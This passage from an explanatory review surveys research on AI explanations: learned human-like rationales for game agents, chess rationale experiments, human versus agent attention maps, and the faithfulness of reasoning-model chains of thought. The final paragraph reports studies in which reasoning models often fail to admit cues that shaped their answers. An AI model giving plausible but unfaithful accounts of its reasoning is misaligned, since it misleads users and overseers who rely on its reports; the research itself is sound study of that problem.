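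The 2019 paper reports two further studies. In the first, 128 people watched five moves, each with three rationales. The system generated one, and the other two were players' comments, one that three researchers had agreed was the best and one picked at random. Participants rated how far each rationale gave them confidence in the agent, sounded human, justified the move and helped them understand it. The system's rationales scored significantly higher than the random comments and lower than the best comments on all four measures. The researchers acknowledge that random comments set a low standard, and some of these comments mentioned objects that weren't on the screen.

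The rating for understanding measured only whether people felt a rationale had helped. Some participants seem to have judged this by asking whether they would have given the same reasons themselves. That would be a poor way to judge explanations of an agent that doesn't decide as they do. It may have worked well in this study because the researchers took the five moves from human players. But this means the participants were rating human-like reasons for human decisions, so the ratings can't show whether the system explains a learning agent.

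In the second study, 65 people compared the system's two versions on the same moves:

| Question | Preferred focused version | Preferred complete version |
|---|---|---|
| Which makes you more confident in the agent's ability? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had made a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had done something unexpected? | 18 | 45 |

Both versions explained exactly the same moves, so any difference in confidence came from the wording. The longer rationales led people to think that one agent planned further ahead than the other. One participant trusted that agent more because "it thinks about future steps", and thought the other was "prone to mistakes".

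None of these studies included a group that saw the game without an explanation, and none asked participants to predict a move. Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, had a control group but measured how well people played chess rather than how well they understood the program. Sixty non-experts played endgames against the chess engine Stockfish on three consecutive days. One group had no help, one saw the best move highlighted, and two saw the highlighted move with a written rationale. Everyone also played test games without help.

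One kind of rationale used only the numbers with which Stockfish rates a position, such as the danger to the king. A program found the factors that weighed most heavily and put them into a sentence. The other kind could also include facts those numbers don't explicitly represent, such as whether a move gives check or leads to checkmate. Only the group given these fuller rationales played significantly better than the control group. They also won significantly more often than people who saw only highlighted moves, although their individual moves were not significantly better.

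With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the simpler rationales, and the two kinds of rationale did not differ significantly. Still, the results suggest that people learn more when a reason includes what matters to them, even if the program's own rating leaves it out. Such reasons suit a chess lesson, but someone who wants to know why the program chose a move could mistake the added fact for the cause.

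### Where people and agents look

To measure whether an agent's reasons match a person's, researchers need a record of both. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, compared where expert players looked with which parts of the screen affected an agent in six Atari games, including Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout. The experts played almost frame by frame, so they had time to look at whatever mattered. Agents also get into situations that experts avoid, so the team trained a network to predict where an expert would look on any screen. They made the agents' saliency maps with the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues.

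They compared the two maps in two ways. One was an ordinary correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The other, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, mainly penalises an agent for missing what a person looks at. Leaving out a tiny constant, it is

KL = Σ Q log(Q/P)

where Q is a pixel's share of the person's attention, P is its share of the agent's saliency, and the sum runs over all pixels. Suppose a person looks only at a ghost. If the ghost has half of the agent's saliency, KL is log 2, or about 0.69. If it has only 1 percent, KL is log 100, or about 4.6. An agent that responds to the ghost and the score therefore loses little, which is reasonable because people can keep track of a score without looking at it.

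Before training, the average correlation between agents and people was 0.17, because an untrained network already responds to bright or distinctive objects. After training it was 0.32. This is a modest match, but even the network that predicted human gaze reached only 0.56 against real gaze. The agents' scores and their similarity to people rose together during training, which could mean only that practice improved both. But among finished agents trained with several other algorithms, the better players also tended to have more human-like maps. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.63 across five games.

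Some differences came from the discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count in an agent's decisions. The agents' maps were most like people's when γ was 0.9. With γ = 0.9999, the Breakout agent responded mainly to the number of lives left, which people rarely look at because it affects the game only much later. If a person explained this agent's moves by the position of the ball, the explanation would sound sensible but be largely wrong.

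A human-like map also doesn't mean the agent will act sensibly. Guo and colleagues examined 100 screens from just before agents lost a life in each of five games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps were less human-like than usual, and in one example the agent failed to respond to an enemy that a person would have watched. But in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more human-like than usual, and one Ms. Pac-Man agent responded to the ghost much as a person would but still ran into it.

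Developers can use this difference to tell whether an agent missed an object or responded to it badly. End users could wrongly conclude that an agent is safe because it seems to be watching the ghost. No end users saw the study's maps. Because the comparison depends on saliency maps, Guo and colleagues recommend using it to find hypotheses for further tests.

### Three accounts of the same chess position

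Gaze shows what a person looked at but not what they thought about it. *Three-Body Alignment* (Chua, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares reasons given in words, using chess positions from professional tournaments with explanations from grandmasters, commentators who used Stockfish, and language models. The commentators had to supply the reasons for Stockfish's moves because the engine doesn't give any. In one endgame, all three sources recommended moving the same knight, but each to a different square.

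The researchers converted each explanation into 768 numbers representing its meaning, then compressed these to plot the explanations on a map. Explanations from the three sources formed separate groups, and the language model's group did not lie between the other two. But texts can differ in style as well as reasoning. A grandmaster talking after a game would probably sound different from a language model even if both had the same reason for a move.

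The team also tried to make language models explain moves more like grandmasters. They gave the model three grandmaster explanations of similar positions before it chose a move, then measured how closely its explanation matched the grandmaster's explanation of the same position, with 1 being a perfect match. Similarity averaged 0.50 without examples, 0.61 with examples found by ordinary text search, and 0.73 with examples selected for the position.

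Each move's score is exp(−0.005 × loss), where the loss is in hundredths of a pawn. The best move scores 1, and a move that loses a whole pawn scores 0.61. The average score was 0.40 without examples and 0.75 with the selected examples, but scores with those examples were up to 0.3 lower than with the ordinary search. In positions that favoured human-like strategy, the peak score fell from 0.8 to 0.6, roughly the difference between losing half a pawn and losing a whole one.

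Making a model sound more like an expert can therefore make it play better or worse. The similarity scores can't show that the model had adopted the grandmasters' reasoning, because it had just read their explanations and could have copied their style. Nobody tested whether the model's explanations helped people understand it.

### Why a plausible reason can mislead

Milani and colleagues warn about plausible but invalid reasons, and Frogger is one of the two examples they cite. The Frogger researchers accepted from the start that their rationales might not reflect how the agent decides. They gave up some accuracy for explanations that are quick and easy to follow, and suggested adding other kinds where users need more detail. But users may not know when they need more detail, because a fluent reason gives no sign that anything is missing.

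Rationales learned from people are most likely to be wrong about agents that don't reason like people. The Ms. Pac-Man agent trained to lose a life headed for the ghosts on purpose. A program trained on players' comments would have learned only from people who were trying to survive, so it might write, "I went left to reach the pill before the ghost got me." Such agents are also the ones that most need explaining, because users could often work out for themselves why an agent that behaves like a person did something.

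This part of the objection follows from how the system works and needs no experiment. Some evidence also suggests that people's trust doesn't depend on accuracy. The second Frogger study showed that wording alone can make an agent seem more capable. *Let people fail!* (2024), a paper on explainable robots, cites research by Matarese and colleagues in which explanations based on common ground between person and robot could influence people more than accurate ones. Users in the goal experiment by Towers and colleagues were often confident when they were wrong, so they might not notice that a rationale had misled them.

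However, replacing human-like rationales with faithful explanations wouldn't necessarily prevent unfounded trust. In the case study in *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), a robot displayed its real Q-values with no indication of what they were or which actions they belonged to. The paper warns that people's faith in numbers can lead them to trust such a system too much.

None of these studies tested whether rationales make users rely on an agent when they should step in. To test this, researchers could give an agent a hidden fault, show rationales to only half the participants, and count how often each group stopped the agent in time.

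### The case for human-like reasons

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues defend rationales by pointing out that people don't always know why they acted either. People may make up a plausible reason when asked, and listeners still accept it as some insight into the speaker's mind. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a complete account of an agent's calculations. But people can usually guess each other's reasons because they share many of the same goals and senses, which a learning agent may not have.

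A better defence is that a reason can sound human and still come from the agent, as in Experiential Explanations, which builds its sentences from learned values. *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) describes another method, in which a language model writes several summaries of an agent's strategy from records of its behaviour and combines them into one. The results were close to experts' analyses, and users strongly preferred them to clips of the agent. But Admoni also found that more fluent and abstract summaries are harder to check for faithfulness.

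Designers could also build AI systems that actually reason as their users would. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some people won't trust any other kind to make important decisions for them. A model could predict most of people's choices and still reason in a way they would reject. For example, researchers often model people as adding up weighted factors, but many people describe using thresholds instead, such as ruling out any option that falls below a certain standard.

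Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 people in the United States about three imaginary, equally accurate AI systems. One reasoned like a thoughtful person and accurately explained how it had decided. Another also explained itself accurately but reasoned in an unfamiliar way, and the third couldn't explain itself. Most people (86.6 percent) could imagine situations where they would prefer the human-like system. A statistically significant majority preferred it in five of 16 areas, including moral advice and decisions about bail. People tended to prefer the unfamiliar system for tasks such as fixing software and detecting credit card fraud, and the one that couldn't explain itself for predicting the weather.

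The survey also asked about self-driving cars and the allocation of donated kidneys. More than a quarter of participants considered it essential that the AI decide much as they would with enough time and information, and another quarter considered it very desirable. They ranked a human-like system they couldn't modify above an unfamiliar one they could modify, even though both were easy to understand. So they seem to value familiar reasoning not only because it is easy to understand.

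But this doesn't support rationales that sound human without being accurate. The survey described the human-like system as explaining itself accurately, and more than half of the participants rated truthful explanations as essential or very desirable. The descriptions may also have favoured that system, since "thoughtful" and "informed" are more appealing than "foreign". The survey measured what people want, not what they understand. Keswani and colleagues think people would find familiar reasoning easier to understand, but acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly.

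Researchers can check the human-like reasons given by language models trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing, by changing the prompt or the written reasoning and seeing what happens. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave models cues that influenced their answers, and found that three reasoning models admitted this much more reliably than ordinary ones. Reasoning models were still far from fully reliable, though. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier faithfulness rates of 25 percent for a Claude model and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports promising results from training models so that the information behind an answer has to pass through the written reasoning. Even when it does, readers may misunderstand how a model uses that reasoning. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans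 Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked 80 people which of four earlier sentences would change a later one if it were removed. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. In one example, the model's statement that each sprint in a maths problem was 60 metres depended on the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not on the earlier sentence that gave the distance. This was a strict test, because a sentence can change without affecting the model's answer, but it suggests that people can misread even the reasons a model does use.
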